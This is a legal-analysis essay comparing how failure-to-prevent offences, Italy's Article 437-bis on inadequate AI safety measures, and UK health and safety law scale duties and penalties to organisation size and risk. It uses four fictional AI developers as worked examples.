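# Scaling AI safety procedures to developer size and model capability under failure-to-prevent offences

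## The proportionate procedures defence in failure-to-prevent offences

A failure-to-prevent offence is a crime that an organisation commits when someone acting for it does a prohibited act and the organisation cannot prove that it had good enough procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors ordered the act or knew about it. The United Kingdom created its first offence of this kind in section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, and Parliament has since added others for tax evasion and fraud.

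None of these offences concerns artificial intelligence, but lawmakers could copy the design. A company that develops AI models would then be criminally liable for serious harm done by people connected with it, unless it could prove that its safety procedures were adequate. Under the Bribery Act, what counts as adequate depends on the organisation. A five-person exporter and a multinational face the same offence, but a court expects far less paperwork from the exporter. AI developers vary at least as much as exporters do, and a developer's headcount is a poor guide to how dangerous its model might be.

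### Section 7, step by step

Before 2010, a company was guilty of bribery in England only if a person who counted as its "directing mind", in practice someone at the very top, had committed the crime. This rule, called the identification principle, made large companies hard to prosecute, because the person who pays the bribe in a big firm is more often a sales agent abroad. In *Bribery Act 2010* (2018), a memorandum for the parliamentary committee reviewing the Act, the Ministry of Justice described section 7 as the way round this obstacle, because it needs no proof of fault at the corporate centre. Under section 7, the company is convicted of failing to prevent bribery, which is a different crime from bribery itself.

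The prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person associated with the organisation offered, promised or gave a bribe to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for that organisation. An associated person is anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation. The law presumes that employees do, and agents, subsidiaries and some contractors can also qualify. The court looks at all the circumstances rather than the job title. According to the Explanatory Notes to the *Bribery Act 2010*, the briber need not have been convicted or even charged.

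Once the prosecution has proved the bribe, the organisation is guilty on the face of it, whatever its managers knew or intended. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform, had wanted prosecutors to prove negligence by the organisation as well. Critics objected when Parliament examined the draft, and the government left that requirement out of its Bill. This moved the question of how careful the organisation had been from the prosecution's case to the defence's.

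The offence can also apply to bribery that takes place entirely outside the UK. The Ministry of Justice gave the example of a Brazilian engineering company that maintains lifts in the UK. It would commit the offence if a Philippine national paid a bribe for it in Sweden over a project in New Zealand. The ministry conceded that whether a UK court could try such a case in practice was a different matter.

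The organisation is not guilty if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent its associated persons from bribing. It must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, which is easier to meet than the prosecution's standard. But because the burden lies on the organisation, it loses if the evidence about its procedures is evenly balanced. Ministers justified the defence on the grounds that no set of procedures can stop every determined briber and that a complete defence gives companies a reason to build procedures.

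A firm with no safeguards commits no offence under section 7 if there has been no bribe. The ministry wrote that its aim was "to encourage not to oblige". If there has been a bribe and the firm cannot establish the defence, it faces an unlimited fine.

The defence also has a gap that matters more to small firms than to large ones. International Business Times UK's *UK Firms Now on the Hook for Senior Managers' Crimes* (2026) reported that companies have been criminally liable for offences committed by their senior managers since 29 June 2026. The new provision replaced a 2023 rule, according to the Law Gazette's review of *A Theory of Corporate Crime*, and that rule had no procedures defence. If the new provision also lacks one, good procedures would give little protection to a firm run by three people, since the likely offender is also a senior manager.

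### What "proportionate" means

Section 9 of the Act requires the government to publish guidance on preventive procedures. The Ministry of Justice's *Bribery Act 2010 Guidance* (2011) sets out six principles: proportionate procedures, top-level commitment, risk assessment, due diligence on people who act for the organisation, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. The principles are advisory, and a firm that departs from the suggested procedures is not presumed to have had inadequate ones. The court decides whether a firm's procedures were adequate on the facts of each case, and certification to an anti-bribery standard does not guarantee that they were.

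Principle 1 makes size relevant. Procedures should be proportionate to the bribery risks that the organisation faces and to the "nature, scale and complexity" of its activities. They should also be clear, practical and accessible, and the organisation has to implement and enforce them. The principle therefore contains two measures, risk and scale, and one can be high when the other is low.

Under the ministry's commentary, an organisation first assesses the risk across everything it does. The ministry accepted that risk rises to some extent with size, "but size will not be the only determining factor". Some small organisations face quite significant risks and need more extensive procedures than small organisations with limited risks, though they are unlikely to need procedures as extensive as a large multinational's. For example, a very small business might rely on periodic oral briefings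 to explain its policies, while a large one might need extensive written communication. The role of leadership also varies with size. In a small firm the managers may have to design and run the procedures themselves, while a multinational's board sets the policy and gives management the job of operating it.

Small organisations can therefore use lighter procedures, but the ministry made no similar allowance on results. It wrote that the detail will vary between organisations, "but the outcome should always be robust and effective anti-bribery procedures". Anyone hoping to use the Bribery Act as a model of leniency for small AI developers has to account for this demanding standard.

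Proportionality also applies to each relationship separately. If a firm properly concludes that one of its associated persons poses no risk of bribery, it needs no procedures for that relationship, while an agent who negotiates with foreign officials on its behalf may require extensive ones. The ministry expected a trial court to concentrate on the procedures meant to stop the particular person who paid the bribe, so extensive procedures on other subjects would help very little. The court would also consider how much control the organisation had over that person. Control would matter at least as much for an AI developer that has published its model for anyone to download.

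The settlement with Ultra Electronics Holdings, a British defence and aerospace electronics group, shows how a company can have procedures that do not fit its risks. In May 2026 the company entered a deferred prosecution agreement, a court-approved deal in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company pays a penalty and reforms. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* describes three counts of failing to prevent bribery, over airport and government technology contracts in Oman and Algeria. Ultra had anti-bribery policies but no formal process for assessing bribery risk, and its rules on joint ventures were generic. Employees could ignore or get round the forms they had to complete before a bid. Because the company wrongly rated some countries as low-risk, its agents in Algeria avoided the more extensive checks. On the ministry's reasoning, a few strict checks on those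 agents would have been more useful than a long general policy.

Ultra admitted its failings, so no court had to rule on a disputed defence, and courts have had few other chances to do so. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, announced in *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* that it had charged United Insurance Brokers over alleged bribes in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016. It said that this would be its first failure-to-prevent bribery case before a jury if the company contested it. The trial is due in June 2027, according to MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*, when the Act will have been in force for almost sixteen years.

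### The later offences

*Failure to prevent* (Fisher, 2025) lists the later offences, which cover the facilitation of tax evasion (sections 45 and 46 of the Criminal Finances Act 2017) and fraud (section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023). Their defences require "reasonable" rather than "adequate" procedures. An organisation charged under section 199 can prove either that it had the procedures that "it was reasonable in all the circumstances" to expect of it, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. Section 7 has no equivalent of the second option, though the 2011 guidance comes close, since under it a relationship without risk needs no procedures.

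The fraud offence also differs from section 7 in that it applies only to large organisations, which the Act defines by turnover, assets and a threshold of 250 employees. Section 7 has no size limit.

### Threshold, flexible standard and penalty

Size or risk can therefore enter a failure-to-prevent law in three places: who the offence covers, what is expected of them, and how heavily the court punishes a failure. Debates about "proportionate" AI rules often fail to distinguish these choices, which can go wrong in different ways.

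A threshold is a fixed line that decides whether the offence covers an organisation at all. An organisation can check its position in advance from its accounts or computing records, and if it falls below the line it spends nothing on compliance. However, two almost identical organisations on either side of the line are treated in opposite ways, and any organisation near it has a reason to stay small or split itself up. (The 2023 Act blocks the simplest way of splitting up by adding together the figures for a parent company and its subsidiaries.) In principle, too, if failing to prevent fraud is wrong enough for the criminal law, it is hard to see why it stops being wrong in a smaller company. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, argues that Parliament should have given the fraud offence a wider scope. The usual answer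 is cost, since small firms vastly outnumber large ones and most of them will never see a serious fraud. That answer depends on how well the threshold's measure suits the offence, and a measure that suits fraud may suit AI badly.

Section 7 applies a flexible standard to everyone and demands more or less according to circumstances. The standard can follow risk wherever it arises, nobody can escape it by restructuring, and it needs no amendment when technology changes. But it lacks certainty. A small developer would bear the burden of proof and would learn whether its procedures had been adequate only after the harm, from a court. Exporters can at least copy settled practices, such as background checks on agents and rules on hospitality. Practice in AI safety is newer and changes quickly, so a court would have less to compare a defendant with.

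The flexible standard has a second weakness. In *The Future of Corporate Liability*, published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, Giuseppe Di Vetta and Irene Pietropaoli write that what a company can reasonably be expected to do depends partly on its organisational and cognitive resources. For bribery this is fairly harmless, because bigger companies tend to have more agents, more contracts and more dealings with officials, so risk grows with resources. In AI, a small team with enough money can train a very capable model, so a developer can have few staff but pose a large risk. A court would then have to decide whether thin staffing counts in the developer's favour. The 2011 guidance's emphasis on robust outcomes suggests that it should not, but the guidance was not written with small firms that carry more risk than most multinationals in mind.

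Scaling the penalty keeps the duty the same for everyone and lets the judge adjust the punishment with all the facts in view. In Ultra's case, the starting sum was multiplied by 300% because the offence involved corrupting national officials over a sustained period. It was then reduced by 10% for the overlap between the counts and by 45%, out of a possible 50%, for self-reporting and cooperation. The company received no reduction for its earlier attempts at prevention. The resulting penalty of about £10 million implies a starting sum of roughly £7 million, and the company also paid £4.8 million in costs. The calculation did not include the company's size, although the judge considered the likely effect on employees when he approved the agreement.

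Adjusting the penalty avoids the abrupt change that a threshold creates, but it gives organisations no advance guidance on what to do. It also weakens deterrence where harm is large and the defendant is poor, because a court cannot collect a fine that the defendant cannot pay. A smaller fine leaves the other effects of a conviction in place, such as the risk of losing public contracts.

A single law can combine all of these. The 2023 fraud offence applies only to organisations above a size threshold, holds them to a flexible standard, and lets the court set the fine.

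### Four fictional organisations

The table uses four invented organisations to show how much depends on the choice. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | People | Yearly revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 60 staff | $20 million | $1.5 billion | 2×10^26 |
| Company B | 8,000 staff | $20 billion | $15 billion | 10^27 |
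| Firm C | 12 staff | $2 million | – | 10^23, added to another developer's model of 2×10^25 |
| Collective D | Volunteers | – | – | 10^24 |

Lab A also has assets of more than £18 million, and Company B has 200 million users. Firm C fine-tunes an open-weight model, which means it takes a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, and trains it a little further. This uses 0.5% as much computing as went into the original. Collective D, which is not incorporated, trained its own model and released it with open weights.

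Lab A is the difficult case because Company B has 133 times its staff and 1,000 times its revenue but only five times its training compute. A threshold of 250 employees would catch Company B but not Lab A, while a threshold of 10^26 operations would catch both. Under a flexible standard, Lab A would have to defend its procedures in court, where it could argue that they should be judged by what sixty people can manage. If the court based the fine on revenue, even 10% of Lab A's annual revenue would be only $2 million, little compared with the $1.5 billion it has spent on AI.

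A threshold of either kind would exclude Firm C and Collective D. A flexible standard copied from section 7 would cover Firm C, but probably not Collective D, because section 7 applies only to incorporated bodies and partnerships that carry on a business. Even if a court convicted Collective D, it would have no company accounts on which to base a fine, and the model would already be on other people's computers.

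## Criminal offences for inadequate AI safety measures: Italy's law and a proposal for others

Italy already has a criminal offence for inadequate AI safety measures. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 added Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code, and the article took effect on 30 September. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), a legal news report, describes the decree as 22 articles that adapt Italian law to the EU AI Act. The decree also covers police use of AI and compensation claims.

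Under Italy's Article 437-bis, an individual commits the offence by leaving out safety measures, and a company then becomes liable under a separate decree from 2001, whereas under section 7 of the Bribery Act the organisation itself commits the offence. Much of the commentary on the article covers the draft that the government sent to Parliament in June 2026, which ministers amended before giving final approval on 4 August.

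### What Article 437-bis punishes

Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, sets out the elements of the offence from the June draft and the changes that the government announced in August. The offence applies to anyone who designs, trains, produces, markets or professionally uses a high-risk AI system and fails to adopt technical safety measures suited to preventing malfunctions or changes in how the system works, or fails to provide the necessary human oversight. The Code now places this offence directly after an older one on deliberately removing or omitting precautions against workplace accidents.

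"High-risk" has the same meaning as in the AI Act. It covers AI systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. It also covers systems for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, education, hiring, access to essential services, policing and the courts. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it has little influence on the final decision. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk. Rinaldini points out that a company's sector does not determine whether the AI it uses is high-risk. A manufacturer with no other connection to AI may be using a high-risk system if its software filters job applications.

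The omission must also create a concrete danger to someone's life or physical safety, to public safety or to the security of the State. A near miss can therefore support a conviction, whereas section 7 requires an actual bribe. The danger requirement also excludes much of the high-risk list from the offence. A biased hiring tool can deny people jobs, for example, but seems unlikely to put their lives in danger. The article will probably matter most for medical, industrial and infrastructure systems.

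Prosecutors must prove intent or gross negligence. The sentence is a sixth to a third lower for gross negligence. According to Rinaldini, the government's explanatory report took this level of fault from the Italian rules on medical liability, which Parliament reformed in 2017.

Accounts differ on the prison term for endangering public safety. NT+ Diritto, describing the published decree, gives one to five years for an omission that endangers life, individual safety or public safety, and two to eight years for one that endangers the security of the State. Rinaldini puts danger to public safety in the higher band. Her figures come from the June draft, so NT+ Diritto's are the better guide to the law in force, although its short news report may have simplified the wording. Under both accounts, a grossly negligent engineer who endangered a single patient would face at most four years and two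 months.

In August ministers added a separate rule for professional users of high-risk systems. Rinaldini reports that it covers users who intentionally omit human oversight, which suggests that it excludes users who are merely careless. The distinction depends on role, so a hospital with thousands of staff and a clinic with five are both users, while a five-person company that built their software is a developer and can commit the offence through gross negligence. A further paragraph of the article punishes anyone who alters a high-risk system, which is relevant to companies that fine-tune other developers' models.

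### How a company becomes liable

Until 2001, only individuals could be held liable for crimes in Italy. Legislative Decree 231 of that year made companies and associations liable for certain offences that their directors, managers or employees committed in the organisation's interest or to its advantage. This liability is formally administrative, but criminal courts impose it. The list of offences began with corruption and fraud, and Parliament later added workplace deaths, environmental crimes and tax crimes, among others (LaMiaFinanza, *La riforma del D.Lgs. 231/2001*, 2026). The 2026 decree added Article 437-bis.

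The test of interest or advantage is easy to meet when the offence is an omission. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a company can benefit by saving money on safety checks, employing fewer people or getting its system to market sooner. A commercial developer that skipped testing to meet a launch date would therefore meet the test. Outsourcing the technical work does not automatically protect the company.

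Decree 231 also makes the organisation liable when the court cannot identify the individual offender. Rinaldini expects this to matter for AI, because the people who develop, configure and supervise a system may work in different teams or firms. The rule matters more for large developers than for small ones. At Company B, with 8,000 staff, the decision to drop a safety test might be spread over several departments. A law that required a named culprit would therefore favour Company B over Lab A, which has sixty people and where investigators would probably find out quickly who had decided.

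The company has a defence if it has a suitable "organisational model", a documented system of risk assessment, internal rules, training and supervision. When a senior manager commits the offence, Article 6 of the decree requires the company to prove four things:

- its governing body had adopted and effectively implemented a suitable model before the offence;
- it had entrusted supervision of the model to a body with independent powers;
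- that body had done its job;
- the manager had got round the model by fraud.

When a more junior employee commits the offence, the company is liable only if poor direction or supervision made the offence possible. A company with an effective compliance model is not liable.

An organisation's size affects this defence in two ways. Article 7 of the decree requires the organisational model to suit the organisation's nature and size and the type of activity it carries on, wording very close to the British "nature, scale and complexity". Article 6 lets the governing body of a small entity supervise the model itself, without a separate supervisory body, though it does not define "small". This saves a small company money, but the company must still have a model.

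The relaxation may also help less than it seems. Suppose three founders run a developer of medical software and supervise its model themselves. If one of them leaves out a safeguard, the company has to show that this founder fraudulently evaded a system he or she was helping to supervise. A court would not easily accept this, and the argument is even less plausible if the founder was only grossly negligent, since carelessness does not usually involve fraud.

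Italian courts have softened the burden on companies. LaMiaFinanza cites two decisions of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court: the 2014 judgment on the fire at ThyssenKrupp's Turin steelworks and the 2022 "Impregilo bis" judgment. They helped to establish that a company is liable only if a specific organisational failing helped to cause the offence. On 4 August 2026, the day it approved the AI decree, the cabinet approved a bill that would write this principle into Decree 231. Prosecutors would have to identify the gap in the company's organisational model and connect it to the offence. The bill would also end the separate treatment of senior managers and introduce simplified procedures for small and medium-sized companies. Parliament had not yet examined it when LaMiaFinanza reported on it later that month. If it passes, the burden will fall roughly where the Law Commission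 wanted it for bribery.

### The fine in quotas

Decree 231 sets fines in units called quotas. The judge first chooses the number of quotas, based on the seriousness of the offence, the company's degree of responsibility and what it did to repair the damage and prevent a repetition. The judge then sets the value of each quota, between €258 and €1,549, according to the company's income and assets, so that the fine has an effect. For Article 437-bis, Rinaldini gives a range of 600 to 1,000 quotas, which means a fine of about €155,000 to €1.55 million before any reduction.

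| | 600 quotas | 1,000 quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quota value (€258) | €154,800 | €258,000 |
| Highest quota value (€1,549) | €929,400 | €1,549,000 |

The highest fine is ten times the lowest. The company's finances can account for a factor of six, and the seriousness of the offence for the rest. A company can have the fine reduced if it compensates its victims or adopts a suitable model before the trial opens.

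A factor of six is small compared with the differences between AI developers. Company B has 10,000 times the revenue of Firm C, the twelve-person fine-tuner. At an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the lowest fine would be about 9% of Firm C's annual revenue and the highest about 0.009% of Company B's, so the burden on Firm C would still be a thousand times heavier. Lab A is harder to place. A judge might choose a low quota value based only on its $20 million of revenue, but the decree also refers to assets, and a company that has raised enough to spend $1.5 billion on AI would struggle to argue that it can't afford a higher fine. Even the maximum would be about 0.1% of that spending.

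The other sanctions could therefore matter more to a large developer. Rinaldini lists the suspension or withdrawal of licences, a ban on contracts with public bodies, exclusion from subsidies and a ban on advertising. The draft left out the harshest sanction in Decree 231, a ban on carrying on the business, for reasons of proportionality. Losing public contracts would cost a company like Company B far more than €1.5 million, but a contract ban would barely affect a developer that sells nothing to the State.

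### Coverage without a size line

Article 437-bis applies to anyone, including individual engineers, and Decree 231 covers companies and associations of every size, including associations without legal personality. Decree 231 could therefore cover volunteer groups like Collective D, which section 7 would probably miss, if they count as associations. Italian law adjusts its requirements through the type of system, the content of the organisational model and the fine, but it exempts nobody because of headcount, revenue or training compute.

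This produces an odd ranking of the four organisations. Lab A trained its model with 2×10^26 operations, ten times as many as were used to train the model that Firm C adapted. But the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, and a general-purpose model does not become high-risk merely by being very capable. If Lab A offered its model only as a general assistant, it might have no high-risk system at all, and failing to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon would then fall outside Article 437-bis. If Firm C turned its fine-tuned model into software that helps to control a water supply, it would face the full offence, including prison terms. The Italian approach therefore follows risk well when the danger comes from putting AI in a sensitive place, but badly when it comes from what the model can do in anybody's hands.

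Each company has to determine for itself whether it needs special procedures. Rinaldini recommends that companies first list the AI systems they design, train, sell or use and classify them under the AI Act. A company that finds no high-risk systems may need only to document that assessment. One that finds any should adopt controls in proportion to the risk, covering areas such as oversight, incidents, suppliers and training. The 2011 British guidance took the same approach to business relationships that carry no risk of bribery.

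### Meta's objections

Meta, which develops its own AI models, asked Parliament to change the draft in a July 2026 submission to the Chamber of Deputies' committees on constitutional affairs and justice, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*. Its main complaint was that the offence is too vague. The draft gave judges no technical standard for deciding whether a developer's measures had been suited to preventing malfunctions, so the court would create the standard at trial and the developer could not know it when designing the system. Meta argued that this breaches the principle, found in the Italian Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, that people must be able to foresee what is criminal. It added that the problem is worse for AI than for traditional dangerous activities, because technical standards keep changing and even experts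 disagree about what is adequate.

Meta also objected that the draft had no safe harbour, a set of steps that guarantee protection from liability when followed. A prosecutor could charge a company's staff even if the company had complied fully with the AI Act, passed the required conformity assessment and built strong safeguards. The EU had also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so the Italian crime took effect fourteen months before the duties that would most naturally define it.

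The strength of these objections depends partly on how courts read the word "previste". Both the draft that Meta quoted and NT+ Diritto's summary of the published decree use it to describe the safety measures for high-risk systems, and it can mean measures that the rules lay down. On that reading, the AI Act supplies the standard and most of the vagueness disappears, but developers may have little to breach before December 2027. If courts instead read it loosely, as any measures suited to the purpose, the offence applies fully today and Meta's complaint is strong.

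Defenders of the article can answer that only gross negligence or intent leads to a conviction. Rinaldini argues that punishing every technical error would have amounted to strict liability (liability without fault) and driven the most cautious companies out of the market. The gross negligence requirement deals fairly well with Meta's point about disagreement among experts, because a developer that chose one of several defensible tests would rarely be grossly negligent. It gives less protection to a small developer that did not know it needed to test at all, since a court might see such ignorance as the gravest kind of carelessness. The comparison with medicine also supports Meta to some extent, because Italian law protects doctors who follow published clinical guidelines and AI developers do not yet have equivalent guidance. Rinaldini herself hopes that courts will not stretch the negligent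 form of the offence until it becomes strict liability in practice.

The requirement of concrete danger keeps trivial failures out of the criminal courts, but it does not specify which measures are enough. Each firm's risk assessment gives it steps to take in advance and a record to show a judge, but the judge can disagree with it. Neither amounts to the safe harbour that Meta wanted. The bill to reform Decree 231 would come closer, since it would presume that organisational models following recognised guidelines are adequate unless the prosecution shows otherwise. Small companies would gain most, because following a guideline would cost them less than designing their own system. But the presumption would protect only the company, and the engineer could still face prison. The Unione delle Camere penali, the association of Italian criminal defence lawyers, also complains that the bill does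 not clearly oblige judges to assess an organisational model by what the company could have known before the offence. Knowledge of AI risks changes within months, so judging with hindsight could be a serious problem for defendants.

Some of Meta's other arguments were weaker. It gave the penalty as three to ten years in prison, but that is the highest band for altering a system, and the maximum for the omission offence is eight years. It also criticised the clause under which compliance with the AI Act does not exclude liability, but that clause concerns civil claims. Its comparison with other countries is stronger. Meta wrote that Denmark was then the only other member state to have introduced criminal provisions when implementing the AI Act, and that Denmark had limited the penalties to fines.

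Meta wanted criminal liability to depend on a person's role under the AI Act, their operational control over the system and whether they had broken a specific duty that applied to them. It did not ask for a size threshold. It argued that a developer cannot foresee everything that malicious users might do with a general-purpose system. The separate rule for professional users, which ministers added in August, is a small step towards Meta's approach. A test of control would help a small developer that loses control of its system once customers have it, but it would help Meta in the same way.

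### Slabe's proposal

Darryl Slabe's August 2026 proposal is closer to the British offences. It combines a threshold of harm with a defence of reasonable precautions. Neither refers to the developer's size, so the effect on small developers would depend on how a legislature or court defined the threshold and the defence.

A harm threshold excludes minor incidents, whoever causes them. But it does not identify in advance who needs to prepare, because developers cannot know what harm their models will cause. Lab A, Firm C and Collective D would each have to estimate how likely their models were ever to contribute to harm on that scale. Under Italian law, Firm C can at least compare its product with a published list of uses. If the threshold requires the harm to have happened, the law would also apply later than Italy's, and near misses would go unpunished.

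The word "reasonable" leaves more open. A court might decide what precautions to expect from an organisation's staff numbers, from what it could afford, or from its model's dangers. For Lab A, the first test gives a light duty and the other two give a heavy one. Firm C is a harder case because it has little money and few staff, but with a little extra training it obtained a model with nearly all the abilities that another developer paid for. Its duty would be very light if based on its resources, but might be almost as heavy as the original developer's if based on its model. The British fraud offence leaves the same choice to the court, but it has a size threshold, so small resources and large risks seldom conflict.

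A legislature that adopted Slabe's design could specify in the statute that the seriousness of the foreseeable harm determines which precautions a developer must take, and that the developer's size affects only how it organises and documents them. Firm C would then have to run the same essential tests as a larger company, perhaps by buying them from a specialist, but it could record the results in a few pages. Some small developers could not afford the tests and would have to give up their projects. If the legislature found this too harsh, it could let a developer's resources affect which precautions are required, but a poorer developer could then lawfully use weaker safeguards for the same dangerous model.

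## What UK law expects of small firms

UK laws differ on whether a small firm may do less to prevent harm. Under the Bribery Act, a court can accept simpler procedures from a small organisation than from a large one. Under health and safety law, a firm's inability to pay for a precaution does not excuse the firm from taking it. Neither law exempts small firms, and a legislature could model an AI offence on either.

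### Fewer formalities

The Ministry of Justice wrote its *Bribery Act 2010* guidance partly to reassure small firms. In the foreword, Kenneth Clarke, then Justice Secretary, wrote that fighting bribery is "largely about common sense, not burdensome procedures". The ministry told small and medium-sized organisations that some of its suggestions might not apply to them and that they might already have adequate alternatives.

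An appendix illustrates this with case studies, including one about a small exporter that sells through agents in several foreign countries and has identified them as a bribery risk. The ministry suggested that the firm could tell the agents, orally or in writing, that it intends to prevent bribery. It could also ask them for information about themselves, check their answers online, follow up references and add anti-bribery commitments when renewing contracts. Managers could use ordinary staff meetings to describe warning signs, such as evasive answers or payments through unexplained third parties. Staff could have a confidential way to raise concerns.

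None of this needs a compliance department, but the exporter still has to identify its main risk and do something about the people who create it. In another case study, a small manufacturer with no expertise in assessing risk wants to enter an emerging market. The ministry suggested that it make up for this by asking diplomats, chambers of commerce and industry representatives, and then checking what they say.

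The case studies have less authority than the six principles. The ministry wrote that the case studies are not part of the statutory guidance and set no minimum standard, so an exporter that followed every suggestion in them could still lose in court.

### What small exporters did

Ministers worried that small firms might spend too much on complying with the Bribery Act 2010, so they commissioned a survey. Warren, Large and Tweddle (2015) report the results in *Insight into awareness and impact of the Bribery Act 2010*. Their company, IFF Research, telephoned 2,895 firms in January 2014 to reach a target of 500 interviews. The firms had no more than 250 employees and came from a government list of small and medium-sized businesses that exported or planned to. Interviewers spoke to a senior person responsible for overseas business, and did not name the Act at the start so they could measure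 awareness of it.

Of the firms surveyed, 66% had heard of the Act or the failure-to-prevent offence, but only 33% had assessed the risk of being asked for bribes. While 42% said they had procedures to prevent bribery, the survey counted anything the firm thought helped. Among firms with procedures, 94% had financial controls such as bookkeeping and auditing, which most businesses need anyway, and 48%, or about one in five of all firms surveyed, had a written policy signed by staff. Of the firms that knew about the Act, 74% had never heard of the ministry's guidance.

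Among firms that spent money on anti-bribery procedures, the median spend was £1,000, and the mean for the smallest firms was £1,030. The minister responsible, Mike Penning, concluded that small firms were generally taking a proportionate and low-cost approach. The figures support "low-cost" better than "proportionate", since most firms had not assessed the risk that their procedures were supposed to match. Still, only 6% of exporters said that anyone had ever asked their staff or agents for a possible bribe, so doing little may have been reasonable for many of them.

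The survey probably overstates how well prepared small firms in general were. Its response rate was 25%, and it covered exporters, who have more reason than a local builder to know about the Act. A flexible standard relies on firms knowing it exists, and a third of those surveyed did not know this two and a half years after the Act came into force.

### R v Skansen Interiors

Skansen Interiors was closer to the local builder. It refurbished offices, mostly in London, and its staff of about 30 worked in one open-plan room. In 2013 it won two contracts, worth £6 million in total, after a tender run by the property firm DTZ. The prosecution alleged that a DTZ project manager had passed Skansen inside information, or had pressed colleagues to choose it, in return for bribes from Skansen's managing director, Stephen Banks.

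*The Jury is Out on Compliance* describes the case in detail, though Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson wrote it as lawyers at the firm that defended Skansen. The company paid the project manager £10,000 in two instalments, against invoices for surveys and drawings that nobody had produced. When accounts staff queried the entries, senior managers told them to record the payments as overseas subsistence.

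A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, learned that a third payment of £29,000 was due, began an investigation and introduced the company's first anti-bribery policy. Banks agreed to follow the policy but tried to make the payment a few days later, and the company stopped it. Skansen dismissed Banks and another director, reported the matter to the police and handed over its documents, but the Crown Prosecution Service still charged the company.

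Banks and the project manager pleaded guilty, so the verdict on Skansen depended on whether it had adequate procedures. The company argued that a small firm working from one room in one region did not need sophisticated controls, and that staff did not need a detailed policy to know that bribery was wrong. It pointed to older policies requiring honest and open dealings, one of them on a laminated card on the office wall. Invoices needed several approvals, and the contracts with the client prohibited bribery. Skansen also argued that its controls worked because they had stopped the largest payment. According to Freeths' *Inadequacy of adequate procedures under Bribery Act* (2018), it added that no further reasonable step could have stopped such a senior rogue employee.

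The prosecution replied that Skansen had done nothing when the Bribery Act came into force. It had made nobody responsible for preventing bribery, had not checked that staff read its policies, and had kept few records of promoting them. The new chief executive, by contrast, had emailed the new policy to everyone and required staff to click a button to accept it. Most of the measures the prosecution wanted would have cost very little.

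The jury convicted Skansen on 21 February 2018, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction* (2018). The company had been dormant since 2014 and had no assets, so the judge could impose only an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without a punishment. Prosecutors had justified the case by saying it would "send a message" to the industry. In April the court sentenced Banks to 12 months in prison and the man he had bribed to 20 months, according to CMS Law-Now's *Individuals sentenced following the first contested corporate bribery prosecution* (2018).

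It is hard to draw a rule from the Skansen verdict because juries do not give reasons, their verdicts do not bind later courts, and the judge gave no view on what adequate procedures would have been. The jurors may have thought that even a 30-person firm needs a specific anti-bribery policy. They may have accepted Skansen's general policies in principle but found that nobody applied them. Or they may have found the evidence evenly balanced, in which case Skansen lost because it had to prove its defence. Qureshi and his colleagues sensibly advise small companies to adopt documented controls aimed specifically at bribery, but the verdict doesn't prove that the law requires them. Clifford Chance's *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018) concluded that the case left most questions about the defence unanswered.

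The case shows that being small and local did not protect the company, and that prosecutors are willing to charge a small firm that has reported itself. The facts also suggest that when the likely offender runs the business, the most important control is a second person who can block his decisions. Banks ignored the new policy within days, and he was stopped because someone else could refuse the payment. For a small AI developer, the equivalent would be a person other than the founder who can block a release. This costs little money, but it is hard to arrange in a firm where everyone reports to the founder.

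### "Reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff, and other people affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breach is a crime even if no one is hurt, because the duty concerns the risk itself.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a civil claim over a miner's death. The Court of Appeal held that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice", in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The court added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows, in a passage quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators.

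The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main workplace safety regulator, illustrates the test in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. There is no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, though HSE cites a rule of thumb from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under that rule, a measure can cost up to three times its benefit when workers are at risk. When the public is at risk, it can cost up to twice its benefit if the risk is low and ten times if the risk is high.

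This calculation does not take into account whether the firm can afford the measure. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025), the current guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates safety at nuclear sites, tells inspectors to disregard affordability and hold all firms to the same standard "regardless of the size, resources or influence". The Ministry of Defence (2019) described HSE's approach in similar terms. ONR accepts that a firm's difficulty in finding the means, or in deciding what to do first, can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble". That might justify a phased programme of work, but lack of money is still not a defence.

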